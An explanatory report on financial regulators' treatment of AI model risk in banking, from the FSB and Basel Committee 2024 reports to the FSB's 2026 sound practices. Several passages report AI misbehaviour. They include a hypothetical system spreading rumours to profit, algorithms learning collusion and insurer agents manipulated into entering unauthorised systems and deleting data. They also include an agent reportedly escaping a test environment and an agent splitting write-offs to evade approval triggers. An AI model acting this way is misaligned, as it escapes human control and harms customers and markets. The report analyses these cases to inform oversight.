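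A validator has to be both independent and knowledgeable, and few people are both when the model is opaque. Any competent statistician could read the documentation for the loan formula described earlier, refit the weights and dispute the result. But much of what a validator needs to know about a complex model, such as which designs failed or how the team cleaned the data, is known only to the people who built it, and they cannot validate their own work. If a technology company built the model, the bank may have no one who knows these things.

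An outsider can still learn to test such a model, but few people have the skills. The FSB noted that workers who can develop AI models were already scarce and costly, and expected growing demand for people who can manage model and data risks. Banks therefore compete with technology firms for the same specialists. Some banks will probably have validators who are formally independent but rely on the developers' account of the model, which is a poor basis for effective challenge.

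Errors are hardest to correct in a crisis, when large errors are most likely and the bank has the least time to fix them. Suppose unemployment jumps and borrowers default at twice the predicted rate. With the formula, staff can check each weight against the new defaults and may find that long employment protects borrowers less than it used to. With an opaque model, they first have to find out whether the fault lies in the incoming data, one group of borrowers or the whole model, because each needs a different repair.

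Retraining the model helps little at first because few loans made under the new conditions have had time to default. The bank can add a margin to every estimate, which penalises safe borrowers along with risky ones, or it can stop using the model and lend less. If many banks do this at once, faults in their models cause a shortage of credit across the economy. The FSB did not describe this sequence, but it did write that poor model risk governance and a lack of explainability can amplify the problems caused by correlated models.

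Error rates are hard to measure for text outputs because each bank has to decide for itself what counts as an error in a paragraph. Two banks that decide differently could report error rates of 1 and 5 per cent for the same model, and a supervisor could not compare the figures. Rare errors are also hard to measure. If reviewers check 300 answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A bank whose staff ask the model 100,000 questions a year would then have to allow for up to 1,000 false answers, or more if the reviewers missed some.

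When a model's training data are hidden, banks cannot do their usual check that the data are accurate and suit their customers. Disclosure alone would not solve this, because the data may include web pages, social media posts and images, which banks are not used to assessing.

The FSB raised a related concern about the supply of training data. By one estimate, developers might run out of high-quality human-made data as early as 2026, and some were turning to synthetic data, which a computer generates from real data. Models that rely heavily on synthetic data gradually lose information about rare cases. This matters in banking, where rare cases include bank runs and years in which defaults triple. A bank that cannot see a model's training data cannot tell how much of it is synthetic.

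The FSB was concerned that easy access to AI would encourage adoption before governance controls were ready. Staff can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a bank may need months to set rules for it. The FSB also warned that AI systems may lack accountability, meaning that nobody can audit, explain and take responsibility for what they do.

The FSB responded only briefly to these problems. It said that regulated firms subject to model risk rules remain responsible for managing AI, and that using it "will not absolve" them of existing expectations on validation, monitoring, outcomes analysis and data quality. It cited the US guidance of 2011 and rules or principles from Britain, Hong Kong and the international association of insurance supervisors. It added that such standards may suggest other ways to reduce risk when data are limited or unavailable. A bank therefore cannot blame a bad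 decision on the complexity of its model, but it still does not know how to meet a standard that the FSB had just described as hard to meet.

The statement also covers only firms subject to such rules. Many hedge funds, new kinds of lender and technology companies that sell models are not, and the authorities know least about how these firms use AI. The FSB mentioned in a footnote that a few hedge funds claim to use strategies based solely on AI.

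In April 2026 the US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management with a text that does not apply to generative AI or to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that these tools remain subject to the general expectations on risk management. The FSB's principle therefore still holds in the United States, but the detailed guidance behind it no longer covers the models that worried the FSB most.

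### Fraud, disinformation and misaligned systems

The Financial Stability Board also discussed fraud and disinformation, in less detail. Criminals can use generative AI to fake a customer's voice or face, or to submit false insurance claims, and in 2024 such fakes were easier to produce than to detect. Disinformation could start a bank run or a flash crash. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared to move share prices briefly.

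The report covers misaligned AI systems in a single paragraph. The FSB calls a system aligned if it works as intended and complies with legal and regulatory standards. Alignment is difficult because a system pursues whatever objective people give it, and they cannot list in advance every rule it should respect. In the FSB's example, a system told to maximise profit spreads false rumours about a bank to cause a run, while betting that the bank's shares will fall.

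That example is hypothetical, but there is better evidence on collusion. The FSB cited research in which pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge higher prices through collusive strategies, without communicating with each other. Such an algorithm may be making money as its owner wants, so a bank that checks only whether a system works as intended could miss the problem. The FSB proposed no specific control for misaligned systems, and in 2025 it still found it hard to identify indicators that would help authorities monitor them.

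The FSB also briefly considered longer-term effects. AI could favour large banks if the main gains come from building customised applications, or help small banks catch up if cheap ready-made tools are enough. If AI displaces skilled workers, more of them may fall behind on their loans. The FSB regarded these effects as poorly understood.

### Three proposals that authorities "may wish to" consider

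The Financial Stability Board concluded that existing rules address many of these vulnerabilities but may need more work to be comprehensive. It directed three proposals to itself, to standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee, and to national authorities.

To close the data gaps, authorities could run regular or one-off surveys, collect reports from regulated firms and use public disclosures. They could also talk more with financial firms, AI developers, other suppliers and academics.

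All three groups could assess whether current regulation and supervision adequately address the vulnerabilities, both within countries and internationally. They could also consider whether rules that differ by sector put some firms, such as established banks that compete with financial technology companies, at an unfair disadvantage.

To build supervisory capability, the FSB could work with the standard-setting bodies to help authorities share information and good practices across countries and sectors. This may have to include authorities outside finance, such as those responsible for data and privacy. Financial authorities could also use more AI themselves. In 2023, 59 per cent of the authorities in one survey used technology tools for supervision, five percentage points more than in 2022.

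The FSB introduced all three proposals with the words "may wish to", which leaves authorities free to do nothing, and it set no deadlines. In the press release that accompanied the report, the FSB (2024) used stronger terms, saying that the report "calls on" these bodies to act. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the report, also uses stronger terms, describing the proposals as actions that the FSB "recommends".

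The second proposal depends heavily on the first, because an authority cannot judge whether its rules are adequate without knowing what firms use AI for. The FSB asked nothing directly of banks or AI developers in any of the three proposals. It explained that banks cannot check the quality of training data they are not allowed to see, but it did not suggest requiring developers to disclose that data.

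## Where the two 2024 reports agree and differ

The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board published their reports about six months apart and reached many of the same conclusions. The table compares the two reports.

| | Basel Committee, May 2024 | Financial Stability Board, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Banks and their supervisors | The FSB itself, standard-setting bodies and national authorities |
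| Legal weight | None; the implications are neither standards nor guidance | None; the proposals are things authorities "may wish to" do |
| Model risk | A kind of operational risk, which banks limit with controls that depend on a model's impact, complexity and use | Part of one of four main vulnerabilities; it grows if models are harder to validate, monitor and correct |
| Explainability | The right level and type vary with the use and the user | A lack of it obstructs validation and slows repairs in a crisis |
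| Human judgment | One of eight closing implications | Two passing remarks about what firms do |
| Suppliers | Banks compare controls on a supplier's work with those on their own; supervisors assess concentration | The danger depends on how widely firms use a service, how critical it is and how hard it is to replace |
| Correlated models | A few lines in a list of risks to financial stability | One of four main vulnerabilities, with four possible causes |
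| Data | One of eight closing implications, mainly about each bank's own safeguards | Hidden training data, which banks cannot assess and may unknowingly share |

The FSB and the Basel Committee reached almost the same conclusion on regulation. Both thought that existing frameworks may deal with many of the risks, but that other risks may require amendments or new standards. Both hold banks responsible for the models they use, and both found supervisors short of technical skills.

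Both reports also said that banks were cautious with generative AI. These findings are not fully independent, because the FSB cited the Basel report as part of its evidence.

### One bank's controls and many banks' failures

The Basel Committee looked mainly at single banks and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) at the whole financial system, so they were concerned with different models. A regional lender's model that wrongly refuses loans to a few thousand women is material in the Basel sense, because it harms customers and exposes the bank to penalties. The FSB would not class it as a vulnerability, because it would not damage the real economy. The FSB mentioned the legal, reputational and consumer compliance risks of unexplained models only in a footnote.

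Twenty banks could each do what the Basel Committee describes by validating the same model competently, documenting it and putting an analyst in charge of the final decision. All twenty would still share any fault that the validators missed.

The Basel Committee named foundation models as a possible source of concentration and wrote that model errors "could have system-wide impacts". It also noted that AI in trading could amplify price swings. But it gave these points a few lines and did not explain how a model's error would spread. The FSB described this for trading and, more briefly, for lending.

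The Basel Committee used stronger wording about suppliers than the FSB, although its report covers the problem more briefly. It wrote that supervisors "should assess" the systemic risk from banks' dependence on particular service providers, while the FSB suggested only that authorities "may wish to" fill gaps in their data and review their rules. A national supervisor that wants international backing for an inquiry into shared suppliers will therefore find more support in the Basel report.

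### Controls, and reasons to doubt them

The Basel Committee mainly described how banks limit model risk, and the Financial Stability Board mainly explained why that may not work. Several of the controls in the Basel survey depend on something that the FSB thought was scarce:

- Some banks require more validation of generative AI, but validators who are both independent and knowledgeable are hard to find.
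- Some would adopt only models that can trace the sources of their text, but the training data of pre-trained models are often opaque or unavailable.
- Some monitor a model's performance after launch, but error rates for text are hard to produce and hallucinations can be hard to detect.

These objections do not apply to every control. A bank can block public chatbots, keep sensitive data out of prompts or ban generative AI from lending decisions without knowing how the model works. These are probably the most dependable controls in the Basel survey, but a bank that uses them gives up some of what the technology could do.

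On validation, the Committee acknowledged in a footnote that a lack of explainability makes it difficult to assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning its theory, design, data and testing.

The evidence in both reports is thin. The Basel Committee had accounts of what banks do but not of the results, and the FSB had plausible reasons for concern but hardly any measurements. Neither could show that banks with these controls lose less money or treat customers better than banks without them.

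### How much the FSB says about human judgment

The Basel Committee made human judgment the sixth of its eight implications. The Financial Stability Board mentioned it twice, both times while describing how firms use AI. The Board reported that many firms prefer "co-pilot" applications, which support human decisions without replacing them, and that insurers that automate claims often keep some human oversight, but it did not recommend either practice.

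The FSB's subject partly explains the omission. An analyst who checks a loan can catch a mistake in it, but analysts at twenty banks who see similar scores and read the same bad news may well all refuse loans at once. The FSB makes a similar point about markets when it warns about firms pulling their "kill switches" at the same moment.

Human judgment affects the risk from correlated models more than the FSB acknowledged. If banks use similar models but their analysts sometimes overrule the models for different reasons, the banks' decisions will differ more than the models' outputs do. Removing the analysts, as some Italian lenders plan to do for fast loans, would remove that extra variation.

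### Two models taken through both reports

Suppose a bank scores personal loans with a random forest that its own staff built from its past lending. Its credit officers also use an assistant, a language model run by an outside company, to summarise each applicant's file and answer questions about it. Nineteen other banks use the same assistant. The steps below apply the two bodies' general statements to this invented case.

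Under the Basel Committee's approach, the bank would treat its forest-based credit model as material, because the model's errors cost money and harm applicants. An analyst would probably still make the final decision. The bank would study the model's biases, limitations and robustness, and the limits of any method used to explain its outputs after the fact.

The developers might want to add alternative data, meaning information that banks have not traditionally used, such as utility payments. The bank would then have to consider how to get customers' consent and whether data with a short history will keep predicting defaults. It might add further controls because it has to explain refusals to applicants. The Committee also warned that new data can be hard to combine with the older models that estimate how much to set aside for loan losses. A bank that ignored this could approve a loan based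 on one assessment of the borrower and set money aside based on another.

The supervisor might require the bank to give notice before it adopts the model, as many supervisors already do for certain technologies. Some supervisors also have "challenger" tools for credit risk, so the supervisor could compare the model's estimates with its own.

The Financial Stability Board would expect the bank to meet its existing model risk rules, without adding to them. Its concerns would mean more work for the supervisor, who would also have to look at other lenders. Lenders that buy data from the same vendor, or adjust their models to similar risk standards, may all cut lending at the same time. A regular survey could show how many lenders do so. The forest in this example was trained only on the bank's own loans, so it is probably less like other banks' models, although a recession would affect them all.

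For the assistant, the Basel survey suggests a longer list of tasks for the bank. The bank would put it through formal approval, restrict the supplier's use of personal data by contract, test the model for weaknesses and bias, and train officers to recognise its errors. If the bank follows those that limit generative AI to low-risk work, it would also have to decide whether a file summary is part of a lending decision. The supervisor should notice that twenty banks rely on one company and assess the systemic risk.

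The FSB pointed to the rules on third parties that many supervisors already have. These typically require a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, keep an up-to-date list of its suppliers and reassess the risks periodically. The bank should also establish whether the assistant is critical to its lending. At first it is not, because officers can open the files themselves, but it may become critical if the bank later employs fewer officers because the assistant saves them time. The supervisor needs the answer from all twenty banks, because an outage that each bank could survive on its own may still halt much of the country's personal lending for a day.

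An AI assistant that summarizes loan files for officers at twenty banks appears to be one of the internal uses that the FSB expected to have little effect on market correlations, but its summaries also influence lending decisions. If it tended to leave irregular income out of its summaries for self-employed applicants, officers at all twenty banks would refuse many of the same people. Outcomes analysis would not reveal the mistake, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

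A bank following the Basel survey would therefore spend most effort on the forest, which has the larger effect on its own loans. A supervisor following the FSB's approach would give the assistant at least as much attention, because a single fault in it would affect twenty banks.

### Illustration: twenty banks in a downturn

**All figures in this illustration are invented.** Twenty banks each use a credit model that has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a downturn. If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k models fail is

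P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of twenty. Adding up the results for k = 10 to k = 20 gives about 0.000000011, so ten or more models fail together in about one downturn in 90 million. If all twenty banks use the same model, and it fails for all of them or for none, ten or more fail together 5 per cent of the time, or in one downturn in 20.

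In both cases, an average of one bank per downturn has a failure, but the failures are spread differently. With independent models, at least one bank has a failure in about 64 per cent of downturns, so supervisors would regularly see something go wrong. With one shared model, 95 per cent of downturns pass without any failure, so the shared model could look safer for decades.

Twenty separately built models may not fail independently, because a downturn changes the economy for all of them at once. Suppose one downturn in ten is severe, and that each model has a 50 per cent chance of failing in a severe downturn and never fails in a milder one. Each bank's model still has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any given downturn. But in a severe downturn, the probability that ten or more models fail is about 59 per cent, so this happens in about 5.9 per cent of all downturns, slightly more often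 than if the banks shared one model.

To judge whether the system is diverse, a supervisor who finds twenty models in use would also have to know what data they were built on and how they would all behave in the same severe recession.

The shared-model case is too pessimistic in some respects. Banks adapt a common model to their own customers, choose different cut-offs and may overrule it, so one fault would not hurt them all equally. A widely used model may also get more testing. Even if testing cut the model's chance of failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, ten or more banks would still fail together nearly 900,000 times as often as with independent models.

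### What neither body provided

Neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Stability Board set a numerical test for AI models, such as requiring a bank to stop using a credit model once defaults exceed its forecast by a stated margin. Each bank has to choose its own margin, and two supervisors who have read both reports could reasonably disagree about whether the same model is good enough.

There is no capital charge specifically for AI model risk. The Basel Committee classed model risk as operational risk, against which banks already hold capital, but did not suggest any addition for AI. A charge could make a bank hold more capital against loans approved by a model that its validators could not explain, giving the bank a financial reason to choose a simpler model. It would be hard to design, because someone would first have to measure how explainable each model is.

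The third gap is the lack of a validation method for language models. Neither body said how many outputs a bank should check, what counts as an error, or how often to repeat the tests after the provider changes the model. Every test in the Basel survey could miss the fault with self-employed applicants.

### The debate over AI-specific rules

In December 2024, a month after the FSB's report, Crisanto and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute considered whether existing rules for banks and insurers are enough for AI. They examined guidance from international bodies and from jurisdictions including Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how it would apply to decisions on loans and insurance.

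Their first argument for relying on existing rules is that financial regulation already covers the recurring topics of general AI guidance, such as reliability, accountability, transparency and fairness, under governance, risk management and consumer protection. Financial supervisors also tend to be neutral about technology. They once checked whether firms complied with detailed rules, and now mostly check whether firms understand and control their risks. Supervisors can do this whatever kind of model a bank uses.

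In an early 2024 OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions, most respondents had no plans for new rules on AI in finance. Among the authorities that Crisanto and colleagues examined, only Qatar's central bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial firms' use of AI. These findings reflect what authorities preferred in 2024 and don't show whether their existing rules worked.

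Defining AI is a further obstacle. The OECD's definition, which many authorities use as a reference, covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Crisanto and colleagues warned that broad definitions may include basic statistical models long used by the industry. The three-variable loan formula described earlier might well count as AI. A rule written for AI could then burden old scorecards that cause little concern. A narrower definition would tempt banks to argue that their models fall outside it.

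The case for specific rules is strongest where existing ones set a goal without showing how to reach it. Banks must understand their models, for example, but they try to do this in very different ways. In a European Banking Authority survey that Crisanto and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of respondents used Shapley values, 28 per cent relied on fuller reports and documentation, 20 per cent on graphical tools and 8 per cent on sensitivity analysis. Research on credit models has found that some explanation techniques do not reliably capture how a model behaves. Crisanto and colleagues suggested that authorities define the basic concepts and say what qualities a good technique should have.

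Some in the industry would prefer rules that ignore explainability. One proposal is to regulate the controls around a model, and another is to judge only whether its decisions are fair and lawful. Under the second, a supervisor could compare refusal rates without understanding the model. But applicants would not learn from this why the bank refused them a loan, and decisions made in a few good years are weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next recession.

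Human oversight raises a similar problem, because general governance rules make the board accountable but do not say when a person must intervene. Crisanto and colleagues pointed out that requiring human intervention conflicts with the efficiency that banks want from AI, most obviously when a system approves loans automatically. Under a more specific guideline from Qatar's central bank, the person who oversees a high-risk system must have the tools and authority to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar.

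Existing rules are weakest on outside suppliers. A bank is supposed to validate a bought model to the same standard as one it built itself, but the supplier may refuse to reveal its code or other details, and requiring disclosure could expose trade secrets and discourage innovation.

Technology firms propose dividing responsibility, as banks and cloud companies already do for security. The developer would document the foundation model, and the bank would be responsible for how it adapts and uses the model. Crisanto and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for lending. A bank may be unable to explain why it refused a loan if the decision depended mainly on the foundation model, and its customers will probably blame the bank anyway. If suppliers had to explain their part to customers, financial authorities would need to identify and oversee those suppliers.

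Crisanto and colleagues took a position between the two sides. They thought general rules cover most of what is needed, but authorities may have to clarify, revise or add rules in specific areas. They gave priority to AI in a firm's core business and to uses that could seriously affect customers. They also wanted authorities to look at non-bank lenders, which may make the same decisions under lighter rules.

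In the earlier example, the bank built the forest and holds its data, so better guidance on explainers would probably help it meet the existing rules. Guidance to the bank would not be enough for the assistant, because the supplier keeps the training data secret. Only a rule or contract that binds the supplier would help. Neither remedy would prevent twenty banks from choosing the same assistant, because each choice may be reasonable for the bank that makes it, and only an authority that can see all twenty could act on that.

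The FSB's 2024 proposals were for authorities, but by October 2026 it had also identified 12 sound practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

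## The Financial Stability Board's follow-up reports of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a report on monitoring AI adoption. It returned to the question of how many firms use AI, and for what, which the FSB had previously been unable to answer. Like the 2024 report, it was written for authorities. In June 2026 the FSB published a draft of 12 sound practices for firms, followed by the final version on 15 October 2026.

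### What authorities can see

For its 2025 report, the FSB gathered its members' accounts of how they monitor AI and found that this monitoring was at an early stage. Authorities send questionnaires to firms, ask about AI during ordinary supervision, meet with industry and use public information. Questionnaires cover many firms, but the answers soon go out of date, while a supervisor who spends a week inside one bank learns a lot about that bank only.

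Authorities also define AI differently. If one counts random forests as AI and another counts only language models, their results aren't comparable. The FSB regarded this lack of common definitions as an obstacle, along with the cost of collecting data and the difficulty of judging how critical an AI service is to the firm that uses it. It encouraged national authorities to improve their monitoring, and saw a role for itself and the standard-setting bodies in making definitions and indicators more consistent.

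The report includes indicators for the vulnerabilities the FSB identified in 2024 and a case study on dependence on suppliers of generative AI. An indicator is something an authority can track over time, such as the share of banks that rely on one provider.

Measured concentration can depend heavily on whether an authority counts the companies that supply AI models or the cloud companies that run them. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and equals 1 when a single firm has the whole market. Suppose twenty banks buy language models from five companies, which have 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 of the banks as customers. The index is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the three largest suppliers all run their models on the same cloud, and the other two each use a different one, sixteen of the twenty banks depend on one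 cloud company. The index for clouds is then 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. An authority that asks banks only for the name of their model supplier would report the lower figure. Neither figure measures how the banks use the models, for example whether they draft minutes or screen payments with them.

By June 2026, the FSB was reporting that AI adoption "appears to have accelerated" since its 2024 report. Large international banks, big trading firms and asset managers, and payment companies were the furthest ahead. Banks were quickly building AI into their operations and risk management but remained more cautious about using it for core financial decisions involving customers. The evidence still came from surveys and talks with industry, so the hedged wording is appropriate.

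### Twelve practices for firms

On 10 June 2026, firms received the draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB addressed it to all kinds of financial institution, not only banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for it, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work on AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) shows that the final report keeps the draft's structure and its total of twelve practices. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern managing AI from its selection to its daily use.

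| Practice | What a firm does |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides how far to adopt AI and checks that this fits the firm's strategy and the risks it is willing to take |
| Governance and accountability | The firm settles who is responsible for each part of the work |
| AI risk management | It adds AI to its existing risk controls and keeps records of where it uses AI |
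| Organisational adaptability | It updates its skills and rules as the technology changes |
| Risk assessment | It judges the materiality and risks of each use before launch and afterwards |
| Technology selection | It chooses a model that suits the task, its own technical means and the risk |
| Data governance | It keeps the data for training, testing and running AI accurate, complete, reliable and secure |
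| Explainability and transparency | It learns how far it can explain each type of AI, and prefers more explainable types or adds other controls |
| Performance management | It tests and monitors each use, more thoroughly where more is at stake |
| Human oversight | People supervise each use to a degree that fits its risk and autonomy |
| Cyber and ICT security | It rehearses attacks that involve AI and shares information about threats |
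| Third-party risk management | It checks what its outside suppliers provide and prepares for their failure |

Firms need not apply all of these practices everywhere. Large, complex and highly connected firms may need stronger versions, especially where AI supports a critical function, while a small firm may use only the practices relevant to it. The Basel Committee took a similar view in 2024, when it said that controls may vary with a model's impact, complexity and use. Unlike the Committee, the FSB also considers the firm's place in the financial system, because a failure at a well-connected bank can spread.

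None of the twelve practices is about correlated markets, although the FSB named these as a main vulnerability in 2024. Advice to individual firms may achieve little here, because a bank can test its own model but cannot make its competitors' models different from its own.

### Model risk and the choice of a model

Much of the list will be familiar to a bank that followed the US guidance of 2011. The record of AI uses corresponds to the old model inventory, the strictness of controls still depends on materiality, and performance management covers much of validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis. But a record of AI uses is harder to keep than a list of credit models, because an AI feature may arrive in an update to software that staff already use, whereas a credit model enters the bank through a project with a budget and an owner.

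The practice on selection puts more weight than the 2011 guidance did on deciding, before development, whether a complex model is worth having. For example, a hypothetical bank makes £200 million of personal loans a year and loses 60 per cent of each loan that defaults. With a simple formula, 4.0 per cent of the lending defaults, compared with 3.8 per cent with a random forest. The forest saves £200 million × 0.002 × 0.6, or £240,000 a year. If the extra validators, explainers and analysts cost more than that, the formula is the better choice on profit alone. A bank with £2 billion of such loans would save £2.4 million a year and would probably choose the forest, but a fault in it would affect ten times as much lending.

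In 2024, neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee had described a way to validate a language model. The FSB's 2026 draft adds an annex with examples of performance tests for AI and another with examples of explainability for different kinds of AI. It also has about four pages each on performance and explainability, while the 2024 report had a little over one page on model risk. Banks now have more help than before, but the examples don't establish when a result is good enough.

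### Explainability where "appropriate and feasible"

On explainability, the FSB advised firms to understand how types of AI differ and, if appropriate and feasible, to adopt a more explainable type or consider compensating controls. A firm can therefore still use a model that nobody can explain, provided it has considered the alternatives and limits the damage in other ways.

Compensating controls for the random forest might include a cap on the size of loans it can approve. The bank could also run the old formula alongside the forest and send an application to an analyst when the two estimates of default differ widely. Neither control explains the forest, but they limit the loss from a single odd decision. The cap is weaker against a fault that affects many small loans, and the comparison is weaker against a fault that the formula shares.

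This advice is in some tension with the FSB's statement that it does not intend to influence firms' choice of AI technology, because even a conditional preference for explainable models is a preference about technology. The FSB probably included the words "if appropriate and feasible" to avoid appearing to ban language models. They also make the practice hard to enforce, because a bank that wants the most accurate model can nearly always argue that a more explainable one was not feasible.

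### What a bank can ask of a supplier

For AI from outside firms, the FSB wants institutions to focus on performance, transparency, data quality, supply chains, concentration and business continuity. A bank can do some of this without the supplier's help. It can test a bought model's performance on its own files, and switch the model off for a day to see how well it copes. Suppose its credit officers handle 300 files a day with a language model that summarises them, and 120 without it. An outage would cut the bank's capacity by 60 per cent, so the bank should treat the model as critical to its lending, even if it wasn't classified that way when the bank bought it.

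Transparency and data quality depend on what the supplier is willing to disclose. The 2026 practices do not oblige suppliers to disclose more, because the FSB addressed them to financial institutions, not AI developers. A large bank may be able to negotiate a contract that requires more disclosure, but a small one will generally have to accept the standard terms or go without.

Concentration is difficult for a different reason. A bank can notice that its assistant, its fraud software and its own servers all depend on one cloud company, and can move one of them, but it cannot see its competitors' choices. This practice therefore depends on the monitoring that the FSB had called for a year earlier. The Basel Committee's 2025 principles on third-party risk also apply, since they cover banks' outside suppliers in general.

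### Human oversight and AI agents

The FSB advised firms to match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. A complex model that nobody can explain needs closer supervision, but the reviewer also has less to go on when deciding whether an output is wrong. A bank that uses human review to compensate for a model's opacity is therefore relying on that control where it works worst. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB had questioned the value of a human in the loop a month before the draft.

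The draft pointed banks towards using a second AI system to monitor the first, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second system can read every output, which no analyst can do. But if both systems use the same foundation model, they may share blind spots, and the checker will then approve the errors the first system tends to make. A bank would learn more from a checker with a different design and training data, if it can find one.

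The problem is worse with AI agents. A language model that summarises a loan file produces text for an officer to read, but an agent could request the missing documents, update the customer's record, decide on a new repayment plan and send the letter, and the officer may see only the result.

Small error rates add up over a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20), assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself. A bank that tested each step separately would measure 99 per cent accuracy and could miss that nearly one task in five contains an error.

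Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. The FSB's final report includes a case study of a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. In the tests, one agent also tried to delete data files. These findings are a reason to test agents against deliberate manipulation before launch. Banks are still interested in agents. The Asian Banker noted that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, had spoken publicly of plans to deploy agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, but that security concerns still ruled out longer-running ones for corporate use.

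### Approval triggers

The largest reported change between the draft and the final text concerns AI agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB attributed the change to comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks. Policymakers had also become more worried over the summer. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

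Suppose a bank has an agent that rearranges the debts of borrowers in difficulty and handles 1,000 cases a day. The bank could require staff approval before the agent writes off more than £5,000 or uses a system outside an agreed list. If 6 per cent of cases meet one of these conditions and each approval takes ten minutes, staff spend 10 hours a day on approvals. If the bank lowers the threshold to £1,000 and 30 per cent of cases need approval, they spend 50 hours, which is a day's work for about seven people. A lower threshold therefore reduces the savings from the agent, and a bank under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to set it high.

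A trigger of this kind is easy to get wrong. An agent with the goal of closing cases quickly might write off £3,000 twice for the same customer because that is faster than asking for approval to write off £6,000. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. The bank should therefore apply the limit to each customer's total over a period. It should also build the limit into the payment system instead of only writing it into the agent's instructions, because someone may manipulate the agent into ignoring an instruction.

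The FSB also replaced a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees" with one that firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees had some merit, since an agent, like a new member of staff, should have a login, limited permissions and a manager. But banks also rely on an employee's common sense, fear of dismissal and unease when an instruction looks wrong, and it would be unwise to assume that an agent has equivalents. Employees also work at human speed, so a manager has some chance of noticing a bad decision before it is repeated many times.

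### The consultation

The consultation ran until 22 July 2026. The FSB's (2026) published list of respondents includes the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks, the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, AI companies and at least one private individual.

Industry was mainly concerned about how supervisors would use the text. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade group for large banks and securities firms, wanted the FSB to keep to principles and let firms rely on their existing model risk frameworks. It also did not want the practices or case studies to become detailed expectations. The worry about case studies is reasonable. A large insurer can spend weeks attacking its own AI agents to test them, and a supervisor who has read about it might ask a small bank why it has not done the same.

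The argument about existing frameworks is strongest for credit models, which those frameworks have covered for years. It is weaker for generative AI and agents, especially in the United States, where the new model risk guidance covers neither. An American bank that relies on its existing framework for an AI agent would have to extend that framework on its own initiative.

Other respondents wanted more detail. RGP complained in its *Response to Consultation* that the discussion of risks was "far thinner" than that of benefits, with detailed case studies for the benefits and mostly general bullet points for the risks. RGP also pointed out that the FSB had mentioned the risk of not adopting AI, such as falling behind criminals in detecting fraud, without developing the point. The criticism is fair, since the document is meant to help boards weigh benefits against risks, though the life insurer's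 case study does describe something that went wrong.

In its *Response to Consultation*, EthicAI, a British company that sells assessments of other organisations' use of AI, pointed out the gap between what organisations attest and what an assessor finds. EthicAI has a commercial interest in this point, but anyone who has compared a company's policy documents with its daily work will find it plausible. The gap matters for the FSB's approach because a board can declare that it follows all twelve practices, and the FSB cannot check.

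According to DIGIT, the FSB revised the text on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The practices remain a flexible framework that firms adapt to their size and exposure, which was GFMA's main request. But the FSB made the text on agents more specific. A rule that an agent must stop and ask at a set point is more prescriptive than anything in the general advice on proportionate oversight, although each firm still chooses the point.

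### How much weight the practices have

The FSB describes its practices as a "menu". They are not an international standard, and its members have not promised to put them into national law. But the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to the practices when making decisions about strategy, technology and risk, which is stronger wording than the "may wish to" it had used for authorities in 2024.

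The FSB stated that adopting the practices does not release a firm from local law, so a bank that unlawfully refuses an applicant cannot defend itself by showing that it had a sound governance process.

The practices could still gain force through supervisors. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisory practice because they bring together what major financial regulators already want. It advises firms to compare their governance with the practices, keep a central inventory of their AI and strengthen their control of suppliers. Even without a new rule, a supervisor can ask why a bank has no record of its AI systems, and a list from an international body makes the question harder to dismiss. A single list may also be convenient for banks that operate in several countries, if supervisors there interpret it in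 similar ways.

### Frontier AI and the letters to the G20

The FSB prepared the draft while supervisors were becoming anxious about frontier AI, the most capable models available. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* links this partly to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, which had raised questions about financial firms' cyber security. Ho said in the FSB's press release (2026) that recent frontier models showed how quickly the technology's capabilities evolve.

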